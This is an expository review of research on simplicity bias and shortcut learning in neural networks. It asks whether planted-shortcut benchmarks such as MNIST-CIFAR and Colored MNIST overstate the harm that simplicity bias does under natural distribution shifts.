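# Do planted-shortcut benchmarks overstate the harm of simplicity bias on natural data?

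## What simplicity bias is, and what must be true for it to do harm

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained neural networks to use the simplest rule or cue that fits their training data, even when a more complex one is available. A neural network is a program with many adjustable settings, which training changes gradually until the program's outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Usually many rules would match the labels equally well. Which one the network learns depends on its design and the training procedure as well as the examples, and researchers have repeatedly found in experiments that networks learn the simpler ones.

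Researchers credit simplicity bias with enabling neural networks to handle new data at all. They also blame it for some embarrassing failures, but much of the evidence for this comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately added an easy cue to the data. Researchers disagree about whether such results carry over to ordinary photographs, X-rays and text.

### The cow and the pasture

The usual illustration is an image-recognition system that recognizes a cow on grass but not on a beach. In 2018 Beery, van Horn and Perona ran photographs of cows through such a system and printed the five labels it rated most likely for each; *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) reprints the results. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors"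 and "seashore". A third cow, with "water" and "beach" again among the labels, was labelled "mammal" with a confidence of 0.96, but not "cow". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the now-standard explanation that if most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a rule that detects grass gets most of the labels right.

The shape of the animal is a core feature, meaning a cue that defines the label and stays reliable when conditions change. The grass is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but may stop doing so elsewhere. The correlation can still be real. Cows usually stand on grass, so someone guessing from a blurred photograph would be right to take the grass into account. A spurious feature that a model relies on is called a shortcut.

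Ordinary testing rarely exposes a shortcut because the test data is of the same kind as the training data. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy task. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network had high in-distribution (ID) accuracy, meaning accuracy on new data like the training data. Its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, meaning accuracy on data from different conditions, was no better than random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. They note in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image, could not have taken this shortcut, so how easy a cue is to learn depends on the network as well as the image.

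Location in that task is a planted shortcut, a spurious feature that researchers insert into a dataset on purpose. The best-known example is the Dominoes images, which join an easy picture to a hard one, both matched to the same label. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built such a set by joining a handwritten 0 from MNIST to a photograph of a car from CIFAR-10, and a handwritten 1 to a truck. The networks they trained relied on the digit alone. A natural distribution shift, by contrast, is a change between training and test data that comes from how people collected the data (at another hospital, with another camera, in another year) rather than from researchers' edits.

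The predictivity of a cue is how often the cue alone gives the right label in the training data. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A faint watermark, for example, can be perfectly predictive but barely available. Cue redundancy is the degree to which two cues carry the same information about the label. In the Dominoes images, redundancy is nearly complete, so a network can ignore the photograph without doing worse in training.

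Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes average error on the training data. It is the baseline against which researchers compare remedies. A low average error can hide failures on rare cases. Suppose 95 of every 100 photographs show cows on grass or camels on sand, and the other five have the backgrounds swapped. A model that uses only the background scores 95% overall but gets every swapped photograph wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where it does worst, is zero.

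### Why the bias also gets credit

Modern networks can fit almost any labels, including random ones, so their good performance on new data needs explaining. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) examines this using networks that learn functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 128 possible input combinations, and the networks train on 64 of them. The other 64 can take any labels, so about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions fit the training data perfectly, and a learner that picks among them at random predicts no better than chance. The networks do far better when the target function is simple. In the paper's explanation, the number of functions of complexity *K* grows roughly as 2<sup>*K*</sup>, but the probability that a network with random settings expresses any particular one falls roughly as 2<sup>−*K*</sup>. These two effects roughly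 cancel, so the many complex functions do not outweigh the few simple ones. When Mingard and colleagues weakened this bias toward simple functions by widening the spread of the initial settings in one type of network, it generalized significantly worse on simple targets. Both versions did badly on very complex targets.

A bias toward simplicity helps only if the data follow rules that are simple in a similar sense. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) draws this point from the theorem that no learner beats all others on every problem. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out that classical learning theory has proofs linking a small *class* of candidate models to a small gap between training error and true error. They know of no comparable proof for the simplicity of an individual model, which the newer explanations rely on. They conclude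 that calling the preference "Occam's razor" makes a substantive assumption about the data look like a familiar principle. All of this concerns new data from the same source as the training data, whereas the harm argument is about data from a different source.

### The three claims in the harm argument

The argument that simplicity bias makes models fragile requires that networks use the simpler of two cues, that the simpler cue is the unreliable one, and that this cue stops working where people use the model. If any of these claims is false in a given case, simplicity bias does no harm there, at least not in this way.

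Shah and colleagues define a cue's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes by that cue as well as possible. The simplest cues need one straight cut, while a cue whose two classes alternate in five bands needs four. In their example of classifying white swans and bears, color gives a nearly straight boundary that is right except on polar bears, while shape is close to perfect but needs a more complicated boundary. Other researchers measure simplicity differently (Mingard and colleagues use the length of a compressed description), so a result about whether networks use the simpler cue depends somewhat on the measure.

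The claim that the simpler cue is also the unreliable one is about the world, so no fact about networks can establish it. Shah and colleagues say openly that they "hypothesize that spurious features are *simple*". *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* gives the best general argument for this hypothesis. Object recognition took millions of years to evolve and has puzzled engineers for decades, so a trivial solution is implausible, and one that seems to work probably relies on superficial features of the training context. This argument is a reasonable ground for suspicion but a weaker guide to any particular dataset, because many core features are simple (redness, if the task is to pick out ripe tomatoes) and many spurious ones are complex.

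Relying on a spurious feature does harm under a natural shift only if the feature's reliability drops by enough to outweigh its advantage on familiar data. Suppose that in the cow-and-camel photographs the background gives the right label 95% of the time, and the animal's shape gives it 90% of the time because some animals are distant or half hidden. A background rule is then five points more accurate than a shape rule. Suppose also that shape is still right 90% of the time in photographs from a new country. If the background is right 92% of the time there, it has become less reliable but is still the better rule. If it is right only half the time, the background rule is 40 points less accurate than the shape rule.

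An experiment with a planted shortcut tests whether networks use the simpler cue. It cannot test the harm argument's other two claims, about how often simple cues are unreliable and how badly they fail, because the researchers settle both when they build the data, by making the easy cue the spurious one and then scrambling it in the test images so that it carries no information. Overstating the harm here means drawing conclusions about those two claims from evidence about which cue a network uses. The harm argument may still be right, but those claims need evidence from data that researchers did not construct for the purpose.

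Shah and colleagues only "*conjecture*" that the pitfalls of simplicity bias hold beyond their own datasets. Later work tends to be less cautious. The background material of *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) states without qualification that simplicity bias limits the ability of networks to generalize to OOD data, because the simple patterns "may not be valid" in new environments.

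### Reliance on a cue, and simplicity as the reason

People often confuse whether a model relies on a spurious feature with whether it does so because the feature is simple. A model's failure to recognize a cow on a beach is evidence that it relies on the background, but the reason may be that the training photographs contained very few cows on beaches.

That kind of imbalance can be enough by itself to make a model rely on the background. In the photographs where the background is right 95% of the time and the shape 90%, the two cues disagree 14% of the time if they err independently, and the background is right in about two thirds of those cases. The rule with the lowest possible average error therefore follows the background whenever the cues conflict. A learner with unlimited data and no preference for simplicity would arrive at that rule, because ERM minimizes average error. If the shape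 is always right, however, a rule based on shape alone makes no errors, so reliance on the background needs some further explanation, such as limited data or the background being easier to extract.

A network can also rely on a spurious cue that is not simple. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026), a network had to sort images of handwritten digits into small and large, and the images had a watermark in the last column of pixels. Each simulated source of data had its own bank of arbitrary watermark patterns, so the network had to memorize many patterns to exploit them. With moderate amounts of training data, it relied on the shape of the digit. With more data, it switched to the watermarks, which were more predictive in training but would fail on a new source. The preference for a simple rule had protected the network until then, which is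 why the paper calls simplicity bias "a double-edged sword". These cues are planted too, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

The cause is easier to identify with planted data than with natural data. When every training image in a Dominoes set pairs the same digit with the same kind of vehicle, the two predict the label equally well, so any preference for one over the other must come from the network and its training. Natural photographs seldom allow such a clear inference. The distinction also matters in practice, because someone who blames imbalance will collect more photographs of cows on beaches, while someone who blames simplicity will change how the network learns.

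### Who reads the evidence which way

Some researchers, including Shah and colleagues, argue that planted-shortcut benchmarks reproduce on a small scale what goes wrong in real use. Others doubt that easy cues do much damage under certain natural shifts, because models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on them, often along a nearly straight line (a pattern known as accuracy on the line).

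Direct tests of the bias on natural shifts are scarcer. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) note that many earlier studies used simple models or synthetic tasks. They instead adjusted the strength of the bias in CLIP, a family of large models pretrained on images with captions. With a stronger bias, a ResNet-50 rose from 96.0% to 96.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 90.2% to 92.3% on CIFAR-10.1, a variant of the test set with a natural shift. Results were mixed on iWildCam, a collection of photographs from wildlife cameras. A stronger bias raised both the ID and OOD scores of a larger ResNet. In the ResNet-50, the setting with the best average had a higher ID score but a slightly lower OOD score, and a vision transformer had its best average with a weaker bias. These differences are small, and Chang and colleagues chose the best settings by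 averages that include the OOD scores. Still, the results count against the idea that a stronger simplicity bias reliably worsens performance under a natural shift.

A third group accepts that the scores rise together but disagrees about what this implies. They argue that the natural benchmarks are the unrepresentative ones, because in many of them the easy cue still predicts the label in the test data, so the test cannot reveal whether a model depends on it.

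## Experiments with planted shortcuts: joined digits and photographs

Much of the argument that simplicity bias makes networks fragile comes from a 2020 study by Shah and colleagues, whose datasets later researchers have copied or adapted. They tested what a network does when several cues predict the label equally well but one is much simpler. Because nobody has a full list of the cues in a natural photograph, they began with artificial data in which they controlled every cue.

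### The synthetic blocks

Each example in the artificial data is a list of 50 numbers, called blocks, and each block indicates which of two classes the example belongs to. In a linear block, one class has values between 0.1 and 1 and the other has values between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut at zero separates them. In a 5-slab block the classes alternate in five bands along the number line, and in a 7-slab block they alternate in seven. The study counts one straight boundary piece for a linear block, four for a 5-slab block and six for a 7-slab block. One dataset has a linear block and 49 5-slab blocks. Another has a 5-slab block and 49 7-slab blocks. In both datasets, any single block is enough to identify the class every time.

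To find out which blocks a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues randomize some of them in the test data. They replace a block's value in each example with the value from another example drawn at random, leaving the rest unchanged. The block keeps its usual range of values but no longer carries information about the label. The network was relying on the block if its performance falls to chance, and ignoring it if nothing changes. They measure performance with a ranking score (1.0 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) and also compare the network's raw outputs before and after, which would reveal a reliance too slight to change any decision.

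Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all used only the simplest block. Randomizing that block lowered the score to 0.5, while randomizing all 49 others left it at 1.0 and barely changed the raw outputs. Whether networks used a block depended on how simple it was relative to the others. They ignored 5-slab blocks when a linear block was present, but relied entirely on a 5-slab block when the alternatives were 7-slabs. Increasing the number of complex blocks made no difference, even when they outnumbered the simple block 249 to one. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple block, networks with the same amount of data learned the complex blocks and reached 100% accuracy, so the earlier networks could have learned them too.

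Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear cue, one cue in three bands and many columns of noise. After brief training, the weights on the linear cue exceed those on the banded cue by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the number of inputs, and the weights on the banded cue hardly move from their random starting values. This holds even if the gap between the classes is much narrower on the linear cue. A boundary that used both cues would lie further from the examples, so the network is less robust to small changes in its input than it could be.

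Shah and colleagues weakened the linear block so that it gave the right label only 95% of the time, and kept 49 7-slab blocks that always gave the right label. The networks still used only the linear block and got 94% to 95% of new examples right, although the same networks reached 100% when trained on the 7-slab blocks without it. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and other settings did not help. The networks therefore lost about five points of accuracy even on new examples of the same kind as the training data. These were small networks trained on artificial numbers, though, and other researchers have since varied the strength of cues in images more systematically.

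### Digits above cars and trucks

MNIST-CIFAR has the same structure. It joins a 0 to every car and a 1 to every truck, with the digit as the simple cue and the photograph as the complex one. The digit is simpler because a 0 is usually empty in the middle and a 1 is not, while telling cars from trucks takes many more pixels. The set has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) on this set, and all four reached 100% accuracy. When they shuffled the digits among the test images, the networks' ranking scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.53. When they shuffled the photographs instead, the scores stayed at 1.00 and the raw outputs were almost identical. Yet the photographs alone were enough to train a GoogLeNet to tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy. The pattern was the same with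 other digits (1 and 4) and with airplanes and ships in place of cars and trucks.

This reliance on the digit also shows up in two other weaknesses. Shah and colleagues looked for a single small change to the pixels that would disrupt a DenseNet121's predictions on every image, and 99.3% of the strength of the change they found was in the digit. They also note that some systems detect unfamiliar data by looking for unusual network outputs, and these would miss a complete scrambling of the photographs because the outputs do not change.

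### What the researchers tried

Shah and colleagues tested many training variations, but most of them only on artificial numerical data. On that data, networks relied on the simplest block under three optimizers (SGD, Adam and RMSProp), four activation functions, several strengths of dropout and weight decay, and starting weights scaled from a tenth to ten times the normal size. Only pretraining helped, and only somewhat. Shah and colleagues first trained a network on 7-slab blocks alone, then added a linear block and continued training. The network kept some of its reliance on the complex blocks but also came to rely on the linear one. Many practical systems start from a pretrained network, so this result may matter more than its place in an appendix suggests.

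They also tested two remedies that often improve networks. One was ensembling, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. On data made only of 5-slab blocks, with few training examples, single networks got about 75% right. Averaging ten of them added about 20 points because they relied on different blocks. The gain disappeared when the data contained one linear block that predicted the label correctly 75% of the time and many 7-slab blocks that predicted it perfectly. Every network relied on the linear block and made the same mistakes, so ensembles of up to ten stayed at 75%. Averaging helps when networks rely on different cues, but simplicity bias can make them all rely on the same one.

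Adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to fool it, had a similar limit. On a mix of ten 5-slab and ten 7-slab blocks, it made networks resistant to small alterations, but the networks used only the 5-slab blocks. Resisting larger alterations would have required the 7-slab blocks too, and training against them failed, with accuracy at 50%. Shah and colleagues tried only this remedy on the digit-and-vehicle images as well. Accuracy on altered images rose from almost zero to at least 98%, but they report that the networks still ignored the photographs.

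### Ten classes instead of two

A two-class task is unusually easy, so Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) built a harder one in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, pairing each of the ten MNIST digits with one of the ten CIFAR-10 categories. Their network design is also different. One ResNet-18 processes the digit, another processes the photograph, and a final layer combines their features. To test how well the network does without the digit, they replace the digit's features with the average over all digits.

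Ordinary training gave 99.84% accuracy on intact images, 97.44% with the photograph averaged out, and 51.92% with the digit averaged out. A network of the same design reached 88.53% on the photographs when it was trained with shuffled digits, which gave no information about the class. Ordinary training thus lowered accuracy on the photographs by about 37 points, but 52% is far above the 10% expected by chance, so the network did use them. Part of the difference from the two-class result may be due to the separate network for photographs. Part may also be due to the test, since averaging out the digit removes its evidence for any class, whereas shuffling usually provides evidence for the wrong one. A network whose predictions always followed the digit when it conflicted with the photograph could still classify half of the photographs correctly once the digit was averaged out. Addepalli and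 colleagues built the dataset to test a penalty that makes the network's outputs retain more of its internal features. With the penalty, accuracy on the photographs rose to 68%, though a gain on a planted shortcut may not carry over to natural data.

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) repeats the ten-class experiment with a single ResNet-18 and proposes an explanation for why the bias can become extreme. The theory covers networks with one hidden layer whose weights start out very small. At first, each neuron grows almost independently of the others, at a rate set by how closely its response to the training data tracks the labels. Growth is exponential, so small differences in rate become large differences in size. If the fastest neurons grow a thousandfold, a neuron growing at 80% of their rate grows only about 250-fold. The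 network ends up dominated by neurons pointing in a few directions, and adding neurons does not increase the number of directions.

Tsoy and Konstantinov show that, for one family of datasets, the bias then gets worse as training continues toward zero error. The dominant directions keep growing until everything else is negligible by comparison, so the network effectively loses it. The proof relies on an assumption about how a four-neuron version of the network converges, which they support with simulations. It also concerns much simpler networks than a ResNet.

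Their image experiment tests whether something similar happens in practice. At intervals during training, they froze the ResNet and fed it images that paired digits and photographs at random. They then trained a simple new classifier on the network's features to identify the photograph's category. Its accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone. A classifier trained on the same features to identify the digit reached about 99%. Between the 64th and 256th pass through the training data, accuracy on the photographs fell by about eight percentage points, as the theory predicts. This drop disappeared when the size of the new classifier's weights was not limited, but the weights became about 50 times larger. The features still contained the information about the photographs, but it was much weaker than the information about the digits.

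Tsoy and Konstantinov also ran a version in which the digit did not match the photograph in about 5% of the training images. The network still relied mostly on the digit, but the late drop in accuracy disappeared. So at least this part of the extreme result depends on the digit and photograph always matching in training.

### Colored MNIST

The other widely used planted shortcut is color. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced Colored MNIST, in which a model must tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The researchers first flip a quarter of the labels at random, so even a model that recognizes every digit is right only 75% of the time. They then color each digit red or green. Color matches the resulting label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in another, but only 10% of the time in the test set, so the color that indicated one class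 in training usually indicates the other in testing.

A rule that uses only color is right 85% of the time on the two training sets combined and 10% of the time on the test set. A rule that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in training and test. Color and shape disagree in about a third of the training images, and color is right in about two thirds of those. As with the cows and camels, this imbalance alone is enough to make a network follow the less reliable cue. The dataset is therefore a fair test of methods for ignoring unreliable cues but weak evidence about simplicity bias, even though color is the simpler cue.

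Addepalli and colleagues used a variant with only the digits 1 and 5, printed in shades of red and green that indicate the class, and gave the test digits random colors rather than reversed ones. Accuracy fell from 99.9% to 59.1%. Of the 32 features in the network's last hidden layer, 26 closely tracked color and four closely tracked shape. The choice between random and reversed colors has a large effect on accuracy, even when the network and its bias are the same. A network that used only color would score about 50% with random colors and 10% with colors reversed at the rate in the original test set.

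### Where the designs differ from natural data

| Dataset | Easy cue in training | Harder cue on its own | Do the cues conflict in training? | What changes at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class MNIST-CIFAR, Shah and colleagues | Digit, always right | Photograph, 95.4% | Never | Digits shuffled |
| Ten-class version, Addepalli and colleagues | Digit, always right | Photograph, 88.5% | Never | Digit features averaged |
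| Ten-class version, Tsoy and Konstantinov | Digit, always right | Photograph, about 90% | Never, or in about 5% of images | Digits and photographs paired at random |
| Colored MNIST, original version | Color, right 80% or 90% of the time | Shape, 75% | In about a third of images | Color reversed |

In the joined images, the digit always predicts the label and the photograph nearly always does. Few natural cues are that reliable. Backgrounds, hospital equipment and camera settings typically match a label in most images but not all, and the exceptions appear in the training data. A network that relies on grass to recognize cows is therefore penalized slightly for even a few cows on beaches. There is no such penalty when the cues are completely redundant. The 5% experiment suggests that such exceptions matter, though they were not enough to make the network use the photographs properly.

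The gap in difficulty between the digits and the photographs is also extreme. Handwritten digits are among the easiest images in machine learning, and researchers chose them for that reason. In a photo of a cow on grass, the grass is probably easier to detect than the cow, but it varies with season, light and distance, and a cow in the middle of the frame is not especially hard to find.

The tests also destroy or reverse only the easy cue, leaving the harder one as it was in training. A new camera or country would usually change both, and might damage a subtle shape more than a broad patch of color. Shah and colleagues expected some of these limitations to matter, since they offered their datasets partly as a starting point for more realistic ones.

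### Which cue is the core feature?

The joined images have a deeper problem than their lack of realism. The two cues never disagree, so nothing in the training data marks either "read the digit" or "look at the vehicle" as the intended rule. The photograph is the core feature only because the researchers decided it was. Addepalli and colleagues make the same point about their own dataset, which they say has "no differentiation between important features and spurious correlations". They compare it to learning about swans and bears from only white swans and black bears, then meeting a black swan.

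The same bias would look like a strength if researchers scrambled the photographs at test time and left the digits alone. Shah and colleagues in effect ran this test when they shuffled the photographs and found that nothing changed. They rightly took this as evidence that the networks ignore useful information, but it is also evidence that the networks are unaffected by any change to the photographs. Suppose that one half of the image will be scrambled, and that either half is equally likely. A network that uses the digit would average 75%, scoring 100% when the photograph is scrambled and 50% when the digit is. A network that uses the photograph, at GoogLeNet's 95.4%, would average about 73%, so without further information the digit is the slightly better choice.

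People know from outside the training data that an animal's shape makes it a swan and that its color does not. They may also distrust the digit because very easy solutions seem too good to be true. We cannot fault a network for lacking this information if nobody gave it any. Colored MNIST does provide further information, because it has two training sets in which color is reliable to different degrees. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) build on this kind of information in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*. They define a representation as domain-invariant if a given value of it predicts the label in the same way in every source of data. Color fails that test, since it is right 80% of the time in one set and 90% in the other. In the joined images, the digit and the photograph both pass. Even several sources may not be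 enough, and Salaudeen and Koyejo cite earlier work showing that one such method can fail unless there are more sources than spurious features.

This objection does not undermine all the evidence, because a network can use both cues. Shah and colleagues argue that a good network would do so and be confident only when the cues agree. Such a network could not tell whether a 0 above a truck belonged to the first class or the second, but its low confidence could signal the conflict. It also would not lose much accuracy if one cue were simply missing. The 37-point shortfall on the photographs when Addepalli and colleagues averaged out the digit was therefore a real loss, whichever half was the "true" one. The objection also does not apply to the experiment with the blurred linear block, where the training data favored the complex cues and the networks still ignored them.

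A defender of the joined images can also argue that they are meant to be artificial. In a controlled experiment, researchers know which cues are present, how well each predicts the label and that the network can learn the harder one. With photographs of cows, they would have to guess at all of these. One clear case is also enough to refute the idea that a large network with plenty of data will use all the useful information it has. Shah and colleagues describe their datasets as a "testbed" for new training methods. An extreme case suits that purpose because a method that cannot stop a network from relying on the digit alone is unlikely to fix simplicity bias in general.

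This defense is sound, but it supports a claim about what networks can do, not about the size of the harm. Had the test digits still matched the label 97% of the time, a network that used only the digit would have scored 97% and beaten the GoogLeNet trained on photographs. The photograph predicts the label better than the digit only when the digit matches the label less than about 95% of the time.

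## Experiments that vary how strong and how easy the cue is

The joined digits and photographs are an extreme case, so they cannot show how fast the effect fades as the easy cue becomes less reliable or harder to extract. Several groups have since built datasets that let them adjust these two properties separately.

### Two cues with separate dials

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) start by drawing two numbers for each example, a core cue and a spurious cue. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered above zero for one class and equally far below zero for the other. The sign of the number therefore gives the best guess of the class from that cue alone. The cue's predictivity is how often this guess is right, and it rises as the centers move away from zero. A distance of 0.67 from zero gives a predictivity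 of 75%, 1.04 gives 85%, and 1.28 gives 90%.

The network never receives the two numbers themselves. Hermann and colleagues multiply each one by its own random direction in a space of 100 dimensions and add the results:

*x* = *α*<sub>s</sub> *z*<sub>s</sub> *w*<sub>s</sub> + *α*<sub>c</sub> *z*<sub>c</sub> *w*<sub>c</sub>

Here *z*<sub>s</sub> and *z*<sub>c</sub> are the spurious and core cues, *w*<sub>s</sub> and *w*<sub>c</sub> are their directions, and the two *α*s are amplification factors. Raising *α*<sub>s</sub> makes the spurious cue larger in the input without making it more informative. In a photograph, a cue is more amplified if it covers more pixels or varies over a wider range of brightness.

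Their other way to change availability is nesting, which passes a cue through a stack of random layers that mix its values and transform them nonlinearly. The information survives, but a network has to undo the layers to recover it. A core cue under several layers is therefore less available than a spurious cue under none, even if both are equally predictive.

Hermann and colleagues measure what a trained network relies on by testing it on an even grid of 900 new inputs that covers all combinations of the two cues. Reliance here is how closely the network's decisions follow the sign of the spurious cue minus how closely they follow the sign of the core cue. They compute the same quantity for the optimal classifier for that data, which linear discriminant analysis can find. Shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's reliance. A bias of zero means the network uses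 the spurious cue exactly as much as the statistics justify, and a positive bias (up to 1) means it uses the cue too much.

### How much reliance is right

The subtraction matters because an ideal learner uses a partly reliable cue. Suppose the core cue is right 90% of the time, the spurious cue is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. The best rule is a weighted sum of the two cues, with about 1.9 times as much weight on the core cue (1.28 against 0.67). Its accuracy is the share of a bell curve below √(1.28² + 0.67²), or 1.45, which is about 92.6%. The spurious cue adds 2.6 points because it decides some examples in which the core cue is close to zero.

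If the spurious cue becomes pure noise where people use the model, the rule that uses both cues scores about 87.2%. If the cue reverses and is right only 25% of the time, the rule scores about 79.4%. A learner that ignored the spurious cue would score 90% in every case. Using both cues therefore gains 2.6 points when nothing changes and loses 10.6 when the cue reverses. If the cue either stays the same or reverses, using both raises average accuracy unless reversal happens in more than about one case in five. If the cue either stays the same or becomes noise, using both raises average accuracy unless it becomes noise in nearly half of cases. If the cue only weakens, the rule still beats the core cue alone until the spurious cue's predictivity drops from 75% to about 62%.

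A network with a shortcut bias gives the spurious cue more weight than this. The table also includes a rule that weights both cues equally and one that uses only the spurious cue.

| Rule | Spurious cue still right 75% of the time | Spurious cue is noise | Spurious cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core cue only | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Best weighting for the training data | 92.6% | 87.2% | 79.4% |
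| Equal weighting | 91.7% | 81.8% | 66.6% |
| Spurious cue only | 75.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |

Equal weighting scores less than a point below the best weighting on familiar data, a gap a developer could easily miss. After a reversal, the gap is about 13 points. Equal weighting also does worse than the core cue alone once the spurious cue's predictivity drops below about 70%, so it leaves less room for that cue to weaken.

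The last column also shows why a drop in accuracy is a poor measure of bias. After a reversal, the equal-weighting rule is 23 points worse than the core cue alone, but an unbiased learner would also be almost 11 points worse. Benchmarks such as Colored MNIST, which reverse a cue and report the drop, combine the loss from over-relying on the cue with the loss from sensibly using evidence that later became misleading.

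In the Dominoes images, by contrast, the second cue adds nothing in training. Most pairs of cues fall between this case and full independence. If two cues are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, combining them gives 96.5% accuracy. The combined accuracy falls to about 92.4% if the noise in the two cues has a correlation of 0.6, and to 90% if the cues are copies of each other.

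### When availability overrides predictivity

Hermann and colleagues used the correlation of 0.6 in their main experiments. They fixed the core cue's predictivity at 90%, varied the spurious cue's predictivity from 50% to 90%, and trained each network on 3,200 examples. Their default network had eight layers of 128 units, and they averaged results over ten runs.

When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks favored the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they favored the spurious cue even when it was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues ran further tests on one setting that produced a bias, in which the spurious cue was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the core cue. For those cues, the best possible classifier scores about 90.7%, barely more than the core cue alone, and puts about two and a half times as much weight on the core cue as on the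 spurious one. One network they show in detail had a shortcut bias of 0.53.

Deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data. The bias also depended on the activation function, which each unit applies to its output. Linear networks, which can only draw straight boundaries, had little bias, while networks with ReLU or tanh, two common nonlinear activation functions, had a clear bias even with a single hidden layer. Nesting had a similar effect to amplification. When both cues were equally amplified, networks preferred the one nested under fewer layers.

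An approximate analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer supports the same conclusion. A linear network's sensitivity to a cue does not depend on amplification, but a ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product of amplification and distance from zero. By this formula, an 85% cue needs only about 1.24 times the amplification of a 90% cue to overtake it, and a 75% cue needs about 1.9 times. The analysis gives the direction of the bias but little indication of its size, because the difference between the cues first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure. It also assumes that the examples in each class lie close together. Hermann and colleagues call shortcut bias "an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures", which is a broader claim than they prove.

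Amplifying a cue 64 times may seem far removed from real photographs, so they also tested synthetic images. Each was 224 by 224 pixels and contained a circle and a square at random positions. The circle's color was the spurious cue, and the square's color was the core cue. The square covered 400 pixels, and the circle covered one to five times as many. A ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, relied too much on the circle when the two cues were equally predictive, and more so as the circle grew. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased toward the circle even when its color was less predictive than the square's.

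### Backgrounds and smiles

Hermann and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on photographs from two existing collections. In Waterbirds, researchers pasted pictures of land birds and water birds onto scenes of land or water, so the bird is the core cue and the scene is the spurious one. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with labels for their features. The network had to predict whether a face was labelled "attractive", and the spurious cue was whether the person was smiling.

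Hermann and colleagues kept the bird's predictivity at 99% in Waterbirds, varied the background's, and used training sets of 1,200 images. They tested each network on 1,000 images in which the bird and background pointed to the same label, and on 1,000 in which they conflicted. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy rose sharply on the first set and fell sharply on the second. The optimal classifier was far less sensitive to the background. Smiles had the same kind of effect in CelebA. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the networks use the background and the smile more than the predictivity of those cues justifies, so these cues must be more available.

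This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with artificial numbers. A classifier that could identify the bird in every picture would have almost no use for the background, because the bird gives the right label 99% of the time. A network trained from scratch on 1,200 photographs cannot identify birds that well. If it identified the bird correctly in 80% of images, and the background gave the right label in 90%, its best policy would be to follow the background whenever the two conflicted. The bird is still less available in that case, as the paper argues, but part of the reason may be that the network was trained on too few birds, and networks trained on more might rely on the background less.

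Changing the images gives clearer evidence because it varies availability while keeping the correlation fixed. Hermann and colleagues used masks to separate the bird from the background. They then removed one to eight squares of a three-by-three grid from the background, turned the background gray, filtered out its fine detail or added noise to it. In another test, they changed the size of the bird. They trained at least 500 networks for each type of change and tested them on 400 images in which the background conflicted with the bird.

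Accuracy on the conflicting images rose when the bird was larger and when the background was gray, noisy, blurred or partly missing. Enlarging the bird makes the core cue easier and the spurious cue harder, whereas graying the background leaves the bird unchanged. Heat maps of the pixels that influenced the decision were consistent with these results. They centered on the background for a network trained with the bird at 40% size and on the bird for one trained at 80%.

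The same changes also affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, when Hermann and colleagues retrained only its last layer. They report that pretraining helped, probably because the network had already learned to recognize objects under varied conditions. The results for networks trained from scratch may therefore be too pessimistic for pretrained systems.

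Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, propose measuring availability without altering the images, by calculating how closely a set of labels lines up with the directions in which a network learns fastest. In Waterbirds and CelebA, using a pretrained ResNet-18 and 500 sampled training images, they found that "shortcut labels" lined up better than the true labels. Because they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions, the match between those predictions and the labels is no evidence. The finding about learning speed is more informative, but it also concerns labels picked because the network had learned them. In a cleaner test on MNIST digits with a patch in the corner, availability rose as they enlarged the patch from one pixel to 7 by 7.

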